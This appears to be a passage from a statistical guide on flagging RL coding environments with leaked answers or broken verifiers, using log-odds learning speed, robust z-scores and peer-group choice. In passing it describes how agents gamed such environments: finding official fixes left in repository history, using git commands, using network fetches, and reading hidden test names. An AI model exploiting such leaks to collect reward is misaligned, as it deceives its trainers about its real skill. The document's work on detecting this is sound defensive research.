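| A | One file | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| B | One file | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| C | One file | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| D | One file | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| E | One file | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| F | One file | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| G | Several files | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| H | Several files | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| I | Several files | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| J | Several files | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
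| K | Several files | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| L | Several files | 0.12 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

The last column uses log odds. If $p$ is the pass rate, the odds of passing are $p/(1-p)$, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. Learning speed is the change between two points in training:

$$\text{learning speed} = \ln\frac{p_{200}}{1-p_{200}} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For G, the log odds rise from $\ln(0.10/0.90) = -2.20$ to $\ln(0.18/0.82) = -1.52$, so the learning speed is 0.68 per 200 steps. For L, they rise from −1.99 to 0.24, a learning speed of 2.23, so the odds of passing roughly doubled in G and rose about ninefold in L.

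Raw gains would be simpler, but the same gain means different things at different pass rates. A rise from 2% to 6% triples the number of successes and is a gain of 1.14 in log odds, while a rise from 50% to 54% increases successes by only 8% and is a gain of 0.16. Raw gains are also limited near 100%, since an environment at 97% can gain only three more points however well the model learns. In the table, the one-file environments gained 20 to 24 points and the multi-file environments (G to K) gained 7 to 10, so the multi-file environments look two or three times slower in raw gains, but the difference is much smaller in log odds.

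Some of the effect of starting pass rate on learning speed remains, and log odds shouldn't be expected to remove it all. Bae and colleagues derive a lower bound, proportional to $p(1-p)$, on how far one round of optimisation can move the model on a task with pass rate $p$. The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but 0.09 at 10%. The model may therefore learn more slowly in hard environments whatever scale is used, which is a reason to compare environments that start from similar pass rates.

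Using log odds also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Khatri and colleagues fit S-shaped curves to pass rates during training, with a ceiling that can be well below 1. Suppose 40% of an environment's tasks are impossible and its pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The learning speed is only 0.24, but on the tasks the model can solve, the pass rate rises from 0.83 to 0.93, a learning speed of 1.03. Impossible tasks can therefore make learning look slow, as random verifier errors can.

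Fast learning can reflect a change in answer format rather than a new skill or a trick. Raj and colleagues trained a model that improved from 48.7% to 84.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which is a learning speed of 1.77. About 95% of the gain coincided with a change in format. The share of final answers that the model put in the box the scorer checked rose from 55% to 92%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed. (Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers, so some may have been wrong anyway.) An environment with a strict answer format could look suspiciously fast for this reason alone. Recalculating the speed from a point after the model has learned the format would help.

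### Pass rates at or near 0 and 1

At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, the log odds are infinite. The usual repair is to add a small count, such as half a success and half a failure. With $x$ passes in $n$ attempts, the log odds become

$$\ln\frac{x + 0.5}{n - x + 0.5}$$

For most environments this makes no practical difference. At step 200, G has 360 passes in 2,000 attempts, and its log odds change by about 0.001.

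The added count strongly affects the learning speed of an environment that starts at a pass rate of zero. Suppose the model passes none of 2,000 attempts at step 0 and 20 at step 200. The pass rate has risen only from 0% to 1%, but the formula gives a learning speed of 3.72, which is faster than L. If the developer adds 1 instead of 0.5, the speed drops to 3.05. This arbitrary choice changes the result by almost as much as G learned in 200 steps. It would be safer to mark the speed as unreliable and judge the environment by its pass rates.

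An environment in which the model never succeeds may still be sound. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that eight failed attempts at a task show only that success is unlikely. A task with a 20% chance of success will fail eight times in a row about one time in six. No success in 2,000 attempts across 250 tasks is much stronger evidence that something is wrong, though a very hard environment could also produce that result.

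Saturated environments, where the model passes almost everything, have the opposite problem. A rise from 98% to 99% gives a learning speed of 0.70, about the same as G's, but it could come from a handful of tasks. The speed over a long interval can also hide an early jump. An environment that reaches 99% by step 50 and stays there has the same average speed over 200 steps as one that climbs steadily to 99%. The remedy is to calculate the speed over the period when the pass rate was between, say, 5% and 95%.

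### Training steps or rollouts seen

The example measures time in training steps, so it compares all twelve environments on the same model at step 200, just as the card team compared all its accounts over the same calendar week. Another option is to count the rollouts that each environment has contributed to training, which can give very different results. H and K both have a learning speed of 0.73 over 200 steps, but if the model had trained on 9,600 rollouts from H and only 1,200 from K, K would be eight times faster per thousand rollouts.

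Measuring learning speed in training steps is misleading when environments get very different amounts of training. An environment may look slow because the pipeline rarely drew from it, or fast because the pipeline drew from it constantly. This can happen in systems that choose environments by their recent rewards, as Zarov and colleagues did.

Learning speed per rollout is misleading when the model learns from other environments. The training run that Raj and colleagues studied contained no tasks that required copying an answer out of a passage. Even so, the model's score on an English test of that skill rose by 11.7 points, and its score on the same test in Indian languages fell by 19.3 points. Speed per rollout is undefined for an environment with no rollouts in training. In the example, most of the model's progress on K may come from training on H and the other repair environments.

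Rollouts in discarded groups do not change the model, so a count of rollouts should at least leave them out. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) found that training accuracy improved faster when more of the sampled problems had mixed results. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that filtering weakens learning on hard tasks, because it pushes the model away from wrong answers it has tried more strongly than it reinforces the rare right ones.

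A third option is to measure learning speed against computing time. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that each step took longer as rollouts grew, but fitting curves to steps or to GPU-hours led to similar conclusions. When a developer compares environments at the same two points in one run, total computing time is the same for all of them.

For peer comparison, learning speed is better measured mainly in steps, because many environments teach overlapping skills. The number of retained rollouts should appear next to each learning speed so that a reviewer can see when an environment received far more or far less training than its peers.

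### How precise the numbers are

At step 200, G has a pass rate of 0.18 from 250 tasks with eight attempts each. If all 2,000 attempts were independent, its standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{2000}} = 0.0086$$

The attempts are not independent, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. The survey statistician Kish described a correction for this, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. With $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between attempts at the same task, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For eight attempts and a correlation of 0.5, this is $1 + 7 \times 0.5 = 4.5$. The standard error is then $0.0086 \times \sqrt{4.5} = 0.018$, and the 2,000 attempts give the same precision as about 444 independent ones.

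A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval, from up to 64 runs per question. In the coding results of Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs on the same 500 tasks. A correlation of about 0.5 would produce that spread, though ten runs allow only a rough check.

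More attempts at the same tasks soon stop helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that repeated judgments of one item, with correlation $\rho$, can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones. The same formula applies to attempts at a task, so at a correlation of 0.5, repeated attempts are worth at most two independent ones. Adding tasks helps much more, and spreading the 2,000 attempts over 1,000 tasks with two attempts each lowers the standard error from 0.018 to 0.011.

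This calculation treats the probe tasks as a sample from a larger pool. If they are all the tasks the environment has, the only error comes from random variation in the attempts, and the standard error for G is about 0.006.

Tasks can also be related to one another. Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, were three times larger after he allowed for the shared passages. Bug repairs from the same code repository probably resemble each other too, so 250 tasks from ten repositories may be weak evidence about repairs in general. The bootstrap, which recalculates the pass rate on many random resamples of the data, can account for this. *evalci* (2026) explains that it should resample whole groups of related attempts, which here means whole tasks or whole repositories. Small environments need more care, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM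 Evals* (2025) warns that the usual normal approximation fails below a few hundred data points.

A learning speed has a larger error than a pass rate because it is calculated from two pass rates. The standard error of the log odds is roughly the standard error of $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, which for G is 0.16 at step 0 and 0.12 at step 200. If the developer had used different tasks at the two points, the learning speed of 0.68 would have a standard error of 0.20. Using the same tasks removes much of this error, because a probe set that happens to be hard lowers both pass rates. If the model's success rates on individual tasks correlate at 0.8 between the two points, the standard error falls to about 0.11.

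G to K have speeds between 0.64 and 0.73, which are too close to rank. L's speed is about 1.5 higher than G's, a gap of nearly six standard errors even with the larger estimate of the standard error, so chance in sampling is very unlikely to explain it. Whether L is an outlier also depends on how much healthy environments of this kind vary.

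## Robust z-scores within a given peer group

At step 200, the model passes 56% of its attempts in environment L and between 15% and 22% in the other five multi-file environments. L is easy to spot in a list of six, but a developer with thousands of environments needs a formula to find such cases automatically. The most familiar formula, the z-score, does not flag L. A version based on medians flags it easily, although the exact score means little with so few peers.

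### Why the ordinary z-score misses L

A z-score is a value's distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A popular rule flags anything beyond 3. Suppose the developer has already settled on the six multi-file environments as one peer group. Their pass rates at step 200 have an average of 0.245 and a standard deviation of 0.156, so L's z-score is

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.245}{0.156} = 2.02$$

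The standard deviation is this large because of L itself. Without L, it would be only 0.026. A more extreme pass rate would barely change L's score, because it would raise the standard deviation almost in proportion. L would score 1.98 with a pass rate of 40% and 2.04 with a pass rate of 100%.

In fact, no member of a group of six can score more than 2.04. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, credit Shiffler with the general result that a z-score in a group of $n$ is at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. The worst case shows why. Let $n-1$ members have the value 0 and the last one the value $ny$, where $y$ is positive. The average is then $y$ and the standard deviation is $y\sqrt{n}$, so the last member's z-score is

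$$\frac{ny - y}{y\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The size of $y$ cancels out. A group needs at least 11 members before any of them can exceed 3.

### The median absolute deviation

Iglewicz and Hoaglin replace the average with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, take each value's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and find the median of those distances. The robust z-score is

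$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \tilde{x})}{\text{MAD}}$$

where $x_i$ is the value for environment $i$ and $\tilde{x}$ is the group's median. The constant puts the score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the middle, so the MAD divided by 0.6745 estimates the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest labelling a value as an outlier if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. By a label they mean that the value deserves investigation, not that it is wrong, which is also the purpose of a suspicion score.

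In order, the six pass rates are 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.56. The median is halfway between 0.18 and 0.19, at 0.185. The distances from it, also in order, are 0.005, 0.005, 0.015, 0.035, 0.035 and 0.375, so the MAD is 0.025. L's score is

$$\frac{0.6745 \times 0.375}{0.025} = 10.1$$

The other five score between −0.9 and 0.9. L's pass rate could be 100% without changing the median or the MAD, so being extreme no longer makes L harder to detect.

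### Leaving L out of its own standard

L is still one of the six values that define what is normal for L. Weston and colleagues avoided this with bank cards by computing the average and spread from an account's peers alone. If the developer does the same here, the median of the remaining five is 0.18, the MAD is 0.01 and L's score rises to

$$\frac{0.6745 \times 0.38}{0.01} = 25.6$$

L's distance from the median has barely changed, but its score has more than doubled because the MAD fell from 0.025 to 0.01. The new MAD depends heavily on small differences among five numbers. If K's pass rate had been 0.16 instead of 0.17, the MAD would have been 0.02 and L's score 12.8. One percentage point is less than K's standard error, so sampling noise could halve or double L's score.

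Park, Kim and Wang (2019) measured this instability in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* by simulating ten million normal samples of each size from 2 to 100. With five values, the spread estimated from the MAD was on average 18% too small. Dividing the estimate by 0.822 corrects that bias but not the random error, which had a standard deviation of about half the true spread.

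A floor on the spread prevents the worst results. The MAD of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.015. But a pass rate like G's has a sampling error of 0.018, so even environments with identical true pass rates would typically show more spread than that. The agreement among these five must be partly luck. The developer can therefore use whichever is larger, the estimated spread or the sampling error:

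$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \tilde{x}}{\max(\text{MAD}/0.6745,\ \text{sampling error})}$$

L's score is then $0.38/0.018$, or about 21. L's own sampling error is 0.024, because pass rates near 50% vary more, and dividing by 0.024 instead gives about 16. L would go to a reviewer with any of these scores. The floor matters more for a healthy environment a few points above peers whose pass rates happen to be close together. H, for example, scores 2.7 without the floor and 2.2 with it.

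Estimating the spread from several similar groups also helps. Park and colleagues do this for a factory control chart by averaging the MADs of ten groups of five readings. In their simulation, averaging reduced the random error in the estimated spread from more than half the true spread to about a fifth of it. They then corrupted one of the 50 readings by adding 50 standard deviations to it. The estimate of three times the standard deviation, which should have been 3, was 9.8 using ordinary standard deviations and 3.1 using MADs.

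The factory groups all had the same true spread, which is a strong assumption to make about environments. The one-file repairs have a robust spread of 0.052 at step 200, more than three times that of the multi-file group without L. In log odds, the spreads are 0.23 and 0.10, a ratio closer to two. L still scores above 10 when those two log-odds spreads are averaged. Borrowing spread estimates across task families with little in common would be much harder to justify.

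### Masking, swamping and the breakdown point

The ordinary z-score would also have worked if L had been left out of the calculation of the average and standard deviation. The other five pass rates average 0.182 with a standard deviation of 0.026, which gives L a score of 14.6. Medians are needed when a second environment is faulty.

Suppose that K leaks its answers too, and that its pass rate is 0.53. K is now one of L's five peers and inflates their standard deviation, so L's ordinary score falls from 14.6 to 2.0. This effect is called masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin show it in ten readings, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two at 8.2 and 8.3. The two high readings have ordinary z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91, but robust scores of about 26.

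Their example of swamping, the opposite error, uses 11 measurements of the strength of gear teeth. The lowest value, 1,958, is far below the rest, but the second-lowest, 2,185, is unremarkable. A test for whether the two lowest values are both outliers still labels both as outliers.

An estimate's breakdown point is the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to push the estimate to infinity. It is zero for the average and the standard deviation, because replacing one value is enough to push either to infinity. It approaches 50% for the median and the MAD in large groups but is lower in small ones. Park and colleagues put it at two bad values in a group of five or six.

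The table below gives robust scores for the example when one, two or three of the six environments leak. Each score compares an environment with the other five, using the floor of 0.018. The leaking environments have pass rates of 0.56 (L), 0.53 (K) and 0.50 (J), and the rest keep their original rates.

| Environment | Only L leaks | K and L leak | J, K and L leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | −0.2 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
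| H | 2.2 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| I | −1.3 | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| J | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| K | −0.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| L | 21.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

With two leaks, the method still finds both and flags nothing else. With three, it flags two healthy environments and none of the leaking ones. Each healthy environment has three leaking peers out of five, which is past the breakdown point, so the leaking pass rates have become the norm. L has only two leaking peers, which is within the breakdown point, but being within it only guarantees that the MAD stays finite. Here the MAD is 0.07, which is large enough to keep L from being flagged.

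A leak in a template that a supplier used for several environments could easily produce such a group. No robust statistic can fix this, because the six pass rates don't show which half is healthy.

### Raw pass rates or log odds

The developer can compute the same score from log odds. L's log odds are 0.24, the median of the other five is −1.52, and their MAD is 0.069. L's score is 17 without a floor, or about 15 with the sampling error of 0.12 as the floor. Using log odds doesn't change the verdict on L, but it can matter for environments with low pass rates.

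On the raw scale, a very low pass rate may be impossible to flag. If a group has a median of 5% and a robust spread of 2 points, an environment in which the model never succeeds scores −2.5, so no environment in the group can reach the −3.5 cutoff. Log odds stretch the lower end of the scale. In a group with a median of 18%, a fall of 9 points changes the log odds by −0.80, while a rise of 9 points changes them by only +0.52. Near zero, however, the stretching has no limit, and the score depends on the small count the developer adds to keep the log odds finite. Log odds are probably the better choice when most of the group lies between about 5% and 95%.

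Both tails are worth checking. A developer looking only for leaked answers could ignore the negative scores and have fewer false alarms to review, but would miss broken environments. Each score should keep its sign, because high and low scores indicate different faults.

### When the MAD is zero

If more than half of the peers have the same pass rate, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. This can easily happen with very hard environments, where several peers have a pass rate of 0%, or with small ones, since an environment with ten tasks and one attempt at each has only 11 possible pass rates.

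Statistical software sometimes switches to another measure of spread when the MAD is very small. The *robScale* function in the R package revss uses the average distance from the median when the MAD falls below 0.0001. It implements a method from *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002), by Rousseeuw and Verboven, for samples of three to eight values. The average distance is rarely zero, but a single leaking peer can inflate it, just as it can inflate the standard deviation. The sampling-error floor seems safer for environments, but it needs some care when every peer has a pass rate of 0%, because the usual formula then gives a sampling error of zero too.

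### Alternatives to the MAD

The MAD is easy to explain but wastes information. *QN SCALE*, a software reference page from the US standards institute NIST, gives the MAD's efficiency on normal data as 37%, which means that the standard deviation would be equally precise with about 37% as many values. The page describes the Qn estimator of Rousseeuw and Croux as an alternative, with an efficiency of 82% and the same 50% breakdown point. Qn doesn't measure distances from a centre, so it doesn't assume that the data are symmetric.

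Qn is 2.2219 times the value about a quarter of the way up the sorted list of differences between all pairs of values. L's five peers have ten such differences, and the third smallest is 0.02, so Qn is 0.044 and L's score is 8.6. Lowering K's pass rate to 0.16, which doubled the MAD, leaves Qn unchanged. The *Qn* function in robustbase, a package for the statistical language R, can also correct the estimate for bias in small samples. Qn looks like a sensible default unless the arithmetic has to be done by hand.

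Another approach keeps the ordinary z-score but lowers the limit to suit the size of the group. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend one such test, the generalized extreme studentized deviate procedure, for normally distributed data. It finds the most extreme value, removes it, recalculates the average and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a chosen number of times. At a 5% significance level, their formula gives a limit of 1.89 for the first step in a group of six, so L's score of 2.02 is significant.

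The procedure can also handle masking. When K and L both leak, L scores only 1.36 at the first step. After L is removed, K scores 1.77, just above the second limit of 1.72, so the procedure declares both outliers. The margin is small, however, and the formula for the limits is most accurate for samples larger than 25.

Binomial limits instead show how surprising an environment's number of passes would be if its true pass rate were the same as its peers'. G's 2,000 attempts carry about as much information as 444 independent ones. With a true pass rate of 18%, that many independent attempts would produce a pass rate above about 24% once in a thousand times. L is far above that limit, and H, at 22%, is within it.

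These limits allow for sampling error but not for real differences between healthy environments. With ten times as many attempts, the limit would fall to about 20%, and H would be flagged even though its tasks may just be slightly easier. Exact binomial calculations are more useful when the counts are small. If the true pass rate is 18%, a model that attempts each of 20 tasks once has about a 2% chance of failing them all. Such a result is worth noting but doesn't prove that the verifier is broken.

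### What the limit of 3.5 means

Iglewicz and Hoaglin chose the conventional limit of 3.5 after simulating 10,000 normal samples of each of three sizes. To keep false alarms at 5%, they needed a limit of 4.19 for samples of 10, 3.78 for 20 and 3.60 for 40. For 10%, the limits were 3.41, 3.26 and 3.22. (The handbook describes these percentages as shares of observations, but a normal observation falls beyond 3.22 only about once in 800 times, so they must be shares of samples with at least one false alarm.) A limit of 3.5 therefore gives at least one false alarm in between 5% and 10% of clean normal groups of these sizes.

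Smaller peer groups produce more false alarms. If the true average and spread were known, a healthy environment with normally distributed pass rates would score beyond 3.5 about once in 2,000 times. When the developer estimates both from five peers, even with the ordinary average and standard deviation, this happens about 3% of the time, or around 30 false alarms per 1,000 healthy environments. The MAD would produce more because it is a less precise estimate of spread, although the floor would remove some of them.

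Pass rates may not be normally distributed. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that methods designed for normal data can falsely flag extreme values in skewed data, and they recommend transforming such data first if a suitable transformation exists. Log odds may suit pass rates, but six values are too few to check a distribution's shape. The false-alarm rate of a 3.5 limit on real environments is therefore unknown until someone reviews a random sample of them.

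Other users of the method have chosen very different limits. The tool hyperfine, which measures how long programs take to run, cites the same handbook but sets its limit at 10. L's first robust score, 10.1, would barely exceed that limit.

A developer who can review 20 environments a week could drop the limit and take the 20 most extreme scores. But too many of the 20 would probably come from the smallest peer groups, because their spreads are the most likely to be far too small by chance. A floor or a borrowed spread is therefore still necessary even when the scores are used only for ranking.

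## Choosing the peers of an environment

L scored 21 at step 200 because its peers were the five other multi-file environments. If its peers were all eleven other bug-repair environments, L would score −0.1, because their median pass rate is 57% and L's is 56%. The same formula would then give the most extreme score, −3.1, to I, a healthy environment with hard tasks.

A developer can pick peers by their labels, by measured attributes such as the length of the solution, or by how they behaved earlier in training. The developer also has to decide how many peers to use and how different they may be.

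### Declared task families

The simplest way to choose peers is to group environments by label and score each one against the rest of its group. A leak or a broken verifier does not change an environment's label, so the environment stays in the same group. A reviewer can also easily see which environments it was scored against.

Labels are often too broad, as "bug repair" is for the twelve environments in the example. A label can also stay the same while the work changes. The 105 long terminal tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reuse environments from older packages. In the 35 environments where the paper compares the new task with the original, the median length of the reference solution rose from 10 lines to 324, so a developer who kept the old labels would treat very different tasks as the same kind of work.

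Narrow labels leave too few peers. Under the packages' own labels, the four largest categories have 15 to 18 of these tasks each, but 18 smaller categories have only 35 tasks between them, and four tasks have no label. If environments were distributed this way, many would have one peer or none. The developer can merge small categories, but should do so before looking at the pass rates. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to put an odd environment in whichever category makes it look normal.

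Labels are less trustworthy when suppliers assign them. Two suppliers may mean different things by "repository repair", and a supplier whose environment looks too easy gains from placing it in an easier family. If L's supplier labelled it as a one-file repair, L would score −1.4 at step 200 against A to F. Its learning speed of 2.23 would still make it stand out, because theirs are all between 0.81 and 0.99. The buyer can catch this mislabelling by counting the files that each reference solution changes. It seems best for the buyer to define the families and check the supplier's label.

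### Attributes that the buyer can measure

Counting files is a step towards choosing peers by attributes. For each task, the buyer can record the length of the reference solution, the number of tools, the type of verifier, the time limit and the text of the instructions. The buyer summarises each attribute by environment, for example by its median, and puts the attributes on comparable scales so that none dominates. The environments with the smallest total distance from the one being compared become its peers. Lengths need logarithms, because the difference between 10 and 20 lines matters more than that between 300 and 310. If L's typical solution has 120 lines, G's 100 and A's 12, then in natural logs L is 0.18 from G and 2.30 from A. Verifier types have no natural distance, so the buyer may require a match.

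The best evidence on which attributes matter comes from *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026). Al-Haque and Johnson took 45,769 repair tasks that the model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. They tried to predict each task's pass rate from 54 attributes of the reference solution, the repository and the instructions, then checked the predictions on held-out tasks.

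| Attributes used | Share of variance in pass rate explained |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | 37.5% |
| Repository | 35.0% |
| Instructions | 2.5% |
| Reference solution and repository | 40.1% |
| All three | 40.6% |

The most informative attributes were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places the solution edits, and the average gap between those places. Solutions with more deletions and more scattered edits had lower pass rates.

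These results support matching repair environments on the size and spread of their solutions. They give little support to matching on the text of the instructions, although Al-Haque and Johnson measured features such as sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns rather than subject matter. Wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty, where at least one text attribute was among the five strongest influences on 70% of predictions, compared with 7% for the hardest tasks.

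The predictions were still off by a typical 35 percentage points per task. Averaging over 250 tasks would reduce that to about 2 points if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because predictions for tasks from the same repository are likely to be too high or too low together. The figures may also be somewhat optimistic for unfamiliar repositories, because Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, which allowed tasks from the same repository to appear in both the training and test data. They also studied only one model, mostly on Python code.

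Some attributes are risky to match on because they can be part of the fault. A time limit may be so short that correct solutions fail, and matching on it would compare the environment with others that have the same problem. The reference solution's running time is a safer choice. Matching on network access carries a similar risk. Zarov and colleagues found that network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards in SWE-rebench V2, a set of repair tasks. If environments with network access are compared only with each other, such cheating may look normal. Matching on verifier type is fairer, since test suites and model judges make different errors, but it hides any weakness that all verifiers of one type share.

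Matching on every available attribute can also leave too few peers. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 possible combinations, so most of a thousand environments would have hardly any exact matches. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024), in *Peer-induced Fairness*, faced this problem when they tested whether a lending model treated very small firms unfairly. They combined 15 characteristics of each firm into one number, based on the estimated probability that a firm with those characteristics is very small, and matched firms on that number. For environments, the most useful single number would probably be the pass rate predicted from the attributes, which is also a starting point for statistical adjustment.

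### Environments that behaved alike

Nearest-neighbour selection, the card fraud team's method, needs no labels or attributes. The simplest version for an environment picks as its peers the environments with pass rates closest to its own at step 0.

L starts at 12%. Its five nearest neighbours are H at 12%, J at 11%, G at 10%, K at 9% and I at 8%, while the next closest, F, starts at 36%. The method therefore recovers the multi-file group without using the number of files in any task. L's score at step 200 is 21, the same as with the correct label.

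This approach also accounts for differences that nobody thought to measure. If an environment has unusually clear instructions, its starting pass rate will be higher, and its neighbours will be environments that are about equally easy for the model.

### When the leak is open from the start

Now suppose that the answers in L were easy to find from the first rollout. L starts at 42% instead of 12% and rises to 60%. Its five nearest neighbours are now A to E, the one-file environments that start between 38% and 46%. At step 200 their median is 65% and their MAD is 3 points, so L's score is

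$$\frac{0.6745 \times (0.60 - 0.65)}{0.03} = -1.1$$

The method misses L completely. Learning speed doesn't help either, because L's speed is now 0.73, the same as H's and K's. But L still stands out under the multi-file label, where it scores 23 when compared with G to K.

The table below gives L's score at step 200 for several choices of peers.

| Peers of L | Model discovers the leak during training (12% to 56%) | Leak is open from the start (42% to 60%) |
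|---|---|---|
| Multi-file environments, G to K | 21 | 23 |
| Five nearest by starting pass rate | 21 | −1.1 |
| One-file environments, A to F | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| All eleven other environments | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Nearest neighbours fail in the second case because the leak affects which peers are chosen. It raised the starting pass rate, and the method then used that rate to choose peers with equally high scores. The card team avoided this by choosing peers based on fraud-free months, but a new environment may have no equivalent period without a leak.

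It is safest not to choose peers by any quantity that the fault can change. This excludes the pass rate, and probably also rollout length and the number of tool calls, since a model that copies a leaked fix may finish sooner. In the regression part of their hospital study, Shekhar and colleagues likewise predicted 2017 spending from the chronic conditions patients had in 2016, because the 2017 records might already reflect how the hospital coded its patients. Someone poisoning an environment could also manipulate the attributes used to choose peers, for example by padding the reference solution with pointless edits. The size and structure of a well-known public repository are harder to fake.

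Rajan had a similar difficulty with real coding tasks. He had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and called a task hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, the 28 hackable tasks had pass rates 28.6 points higher than other tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. He then compared this gap with the gaps for random sets of tasks matched to the hackable ones. When he matched on rated difficulty and the size of the correct fix, at most one in 2,000 random sets had a gap that large. When he matched on rated difficulty and whether the attacker could pass the task at all, about 9% did. Pooling three rounds of attacks strengthened the evidence, but the remaining effect was modest.

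Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so matching on whether the attacker could pass it can remove the effect an auditor is looking for. But a task can also be easier to pass because the task itself is easy, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. Rajan concludes that most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

Choosing peers by past behaviour is still useful if the developer also scores each environment against peers chosen by label or attributes. The L that leaks from the start would score −1.1 against the first group and 23 against the second, and that disagreement is a good reason to read some rollouts. Comparing the two scores also finds broken environments. Suppose A's verifier had rejected most correct repairs from the beginning, so that A rose only from 10% to 18%. A would look ordinary next to the multi-file environments that start at the same level, but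 it would score about −11 against its real peers, B to F.

A disagreement doesn't prove a fault, because the label may be wrong or the tasks may be much easier than their attributes suggest. The label is worth checking first because that takes only a few minutes.

### Similarity thresholds and group size

A similarity threshold, as in the hospital study, accepts every environment within a chosen distance as a peer, instead of selecting a fixed number of peers. The distance can be based on attributes or past behaviour, and starting pass rates are the simplest example.

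If peers in the original example must start within 5 percentage points of each other, L has five peers but D has only two. At 10 points, every environment has exactly the five peers of its own type. At 25 points, the two types start to mix, and L gains F as a peer. Fang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in lending: a loose threshold admits firms that are too different, and a strict one leaves too few for the analysis. Shekhar and colleagues chose their threshold after looking at the distribution of similarities between all pairs of hospitals. A gap in such a distribution, like the one between 12% and 36% in the example, is a natural place to set the threshold, though real environments may not have such a clear gap.

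More peers mean fewer false alarms. Under the same assumptions as before, 1,000 healthy environments produce about 30 false alarms with five peers each, about 9 with ten and about 3 with twenty. Few task families will be large enough for the lending test, which needs at least 35 peers per firm because it relies on averages of random samples of 30.

But adding peers only helps while they resemble the target. In the version where the model discovers the leak during training, L scores 21 with its five nearest neighbours, 10 with six, 5.3 with eight, and 3.3 with nine, which is below the limit. Weston and colleagues could draw 100 peers from about 4,000 accounts. The same ratio would give fewer than four peers to each of the 147 environments that Zarov and colleagues trained on.

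Ten to twenty close peers seems a reasonable aim, with five as a minimum. If an environment has fewer than five, it is better to say that the comparison isn't possible and review the environment separately than to accept less similar peers. Showing the distance to each peer next to the score would help a reviewer recognise a weak comparison.

### Peers from one supplier

Environments from one source often share faults because they share code. Zarov and colleagues found a different leak in each of several public collections of repair tasks. SWE-smith introduced each bug as an uncommitted change, so one standard command displayed the bug and another restored the correct code. In SWE-rebench V2, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests.

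*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a leak in SWE-bench-Multilingual that affected every language except Python. The code that prepared the environments removed later changes from the history of Python repositories only, so a model could still find the official fix in the others. After a clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks. Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. A developer who compared the non-Python environments only with one another would probably have missed the leak, because they all had it.

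The healthy members of such a group can look like the outliers. In the example, suppose that one supplier built G, H, I and L with the same faulty template, and that their pass rates at step 200 are 54%, 55%, 57% and 56%. J and K come from two other suppliers and have their usual pass rates of 19% and 17%. The median of all six is 54.5% and the MAD is 2 points, so J and K both score about −12, while the faulty environments all score between −1 and 1. Comparing each environment only with the other five makes this worse, and J and K then score about −15 and −16.

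One remedy is to limit each supplier's share of a peer group. In a group of five, the limit should be two, because the median and MAD can withstand two bad values but not three. J has only one possible peer from outside the large supplier, so the limit would leave it with three peers. Another remedy is to give each supplier one vote. The developer takes the median pass rate for each supplier (55.5%, 19% and 17%) and uses the median and MAD of those three numbers as the standard. The four faulty environments then score about 12 or 13, while J scores 0 and K scores −0.7. This works because the other two suppliers' medians are close. If J and K came from the same supplier, there would be only two medians and no majority to set the standard.

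The developer can also leave the supplier under examination out of the peer group. Judged only against J and K, the four faulty environments score between 20 and 22, though two peers are few to base a standard on. Fang and colleagues did something similar when they compared very small firms only with larger ones, so that any unfair treatment of small firms could not affect the standard. But leaving out the supplier does not protect J, because most of J's remaining peers would still come from the faulty template. The developer also needs to limit the large supplier's influence.

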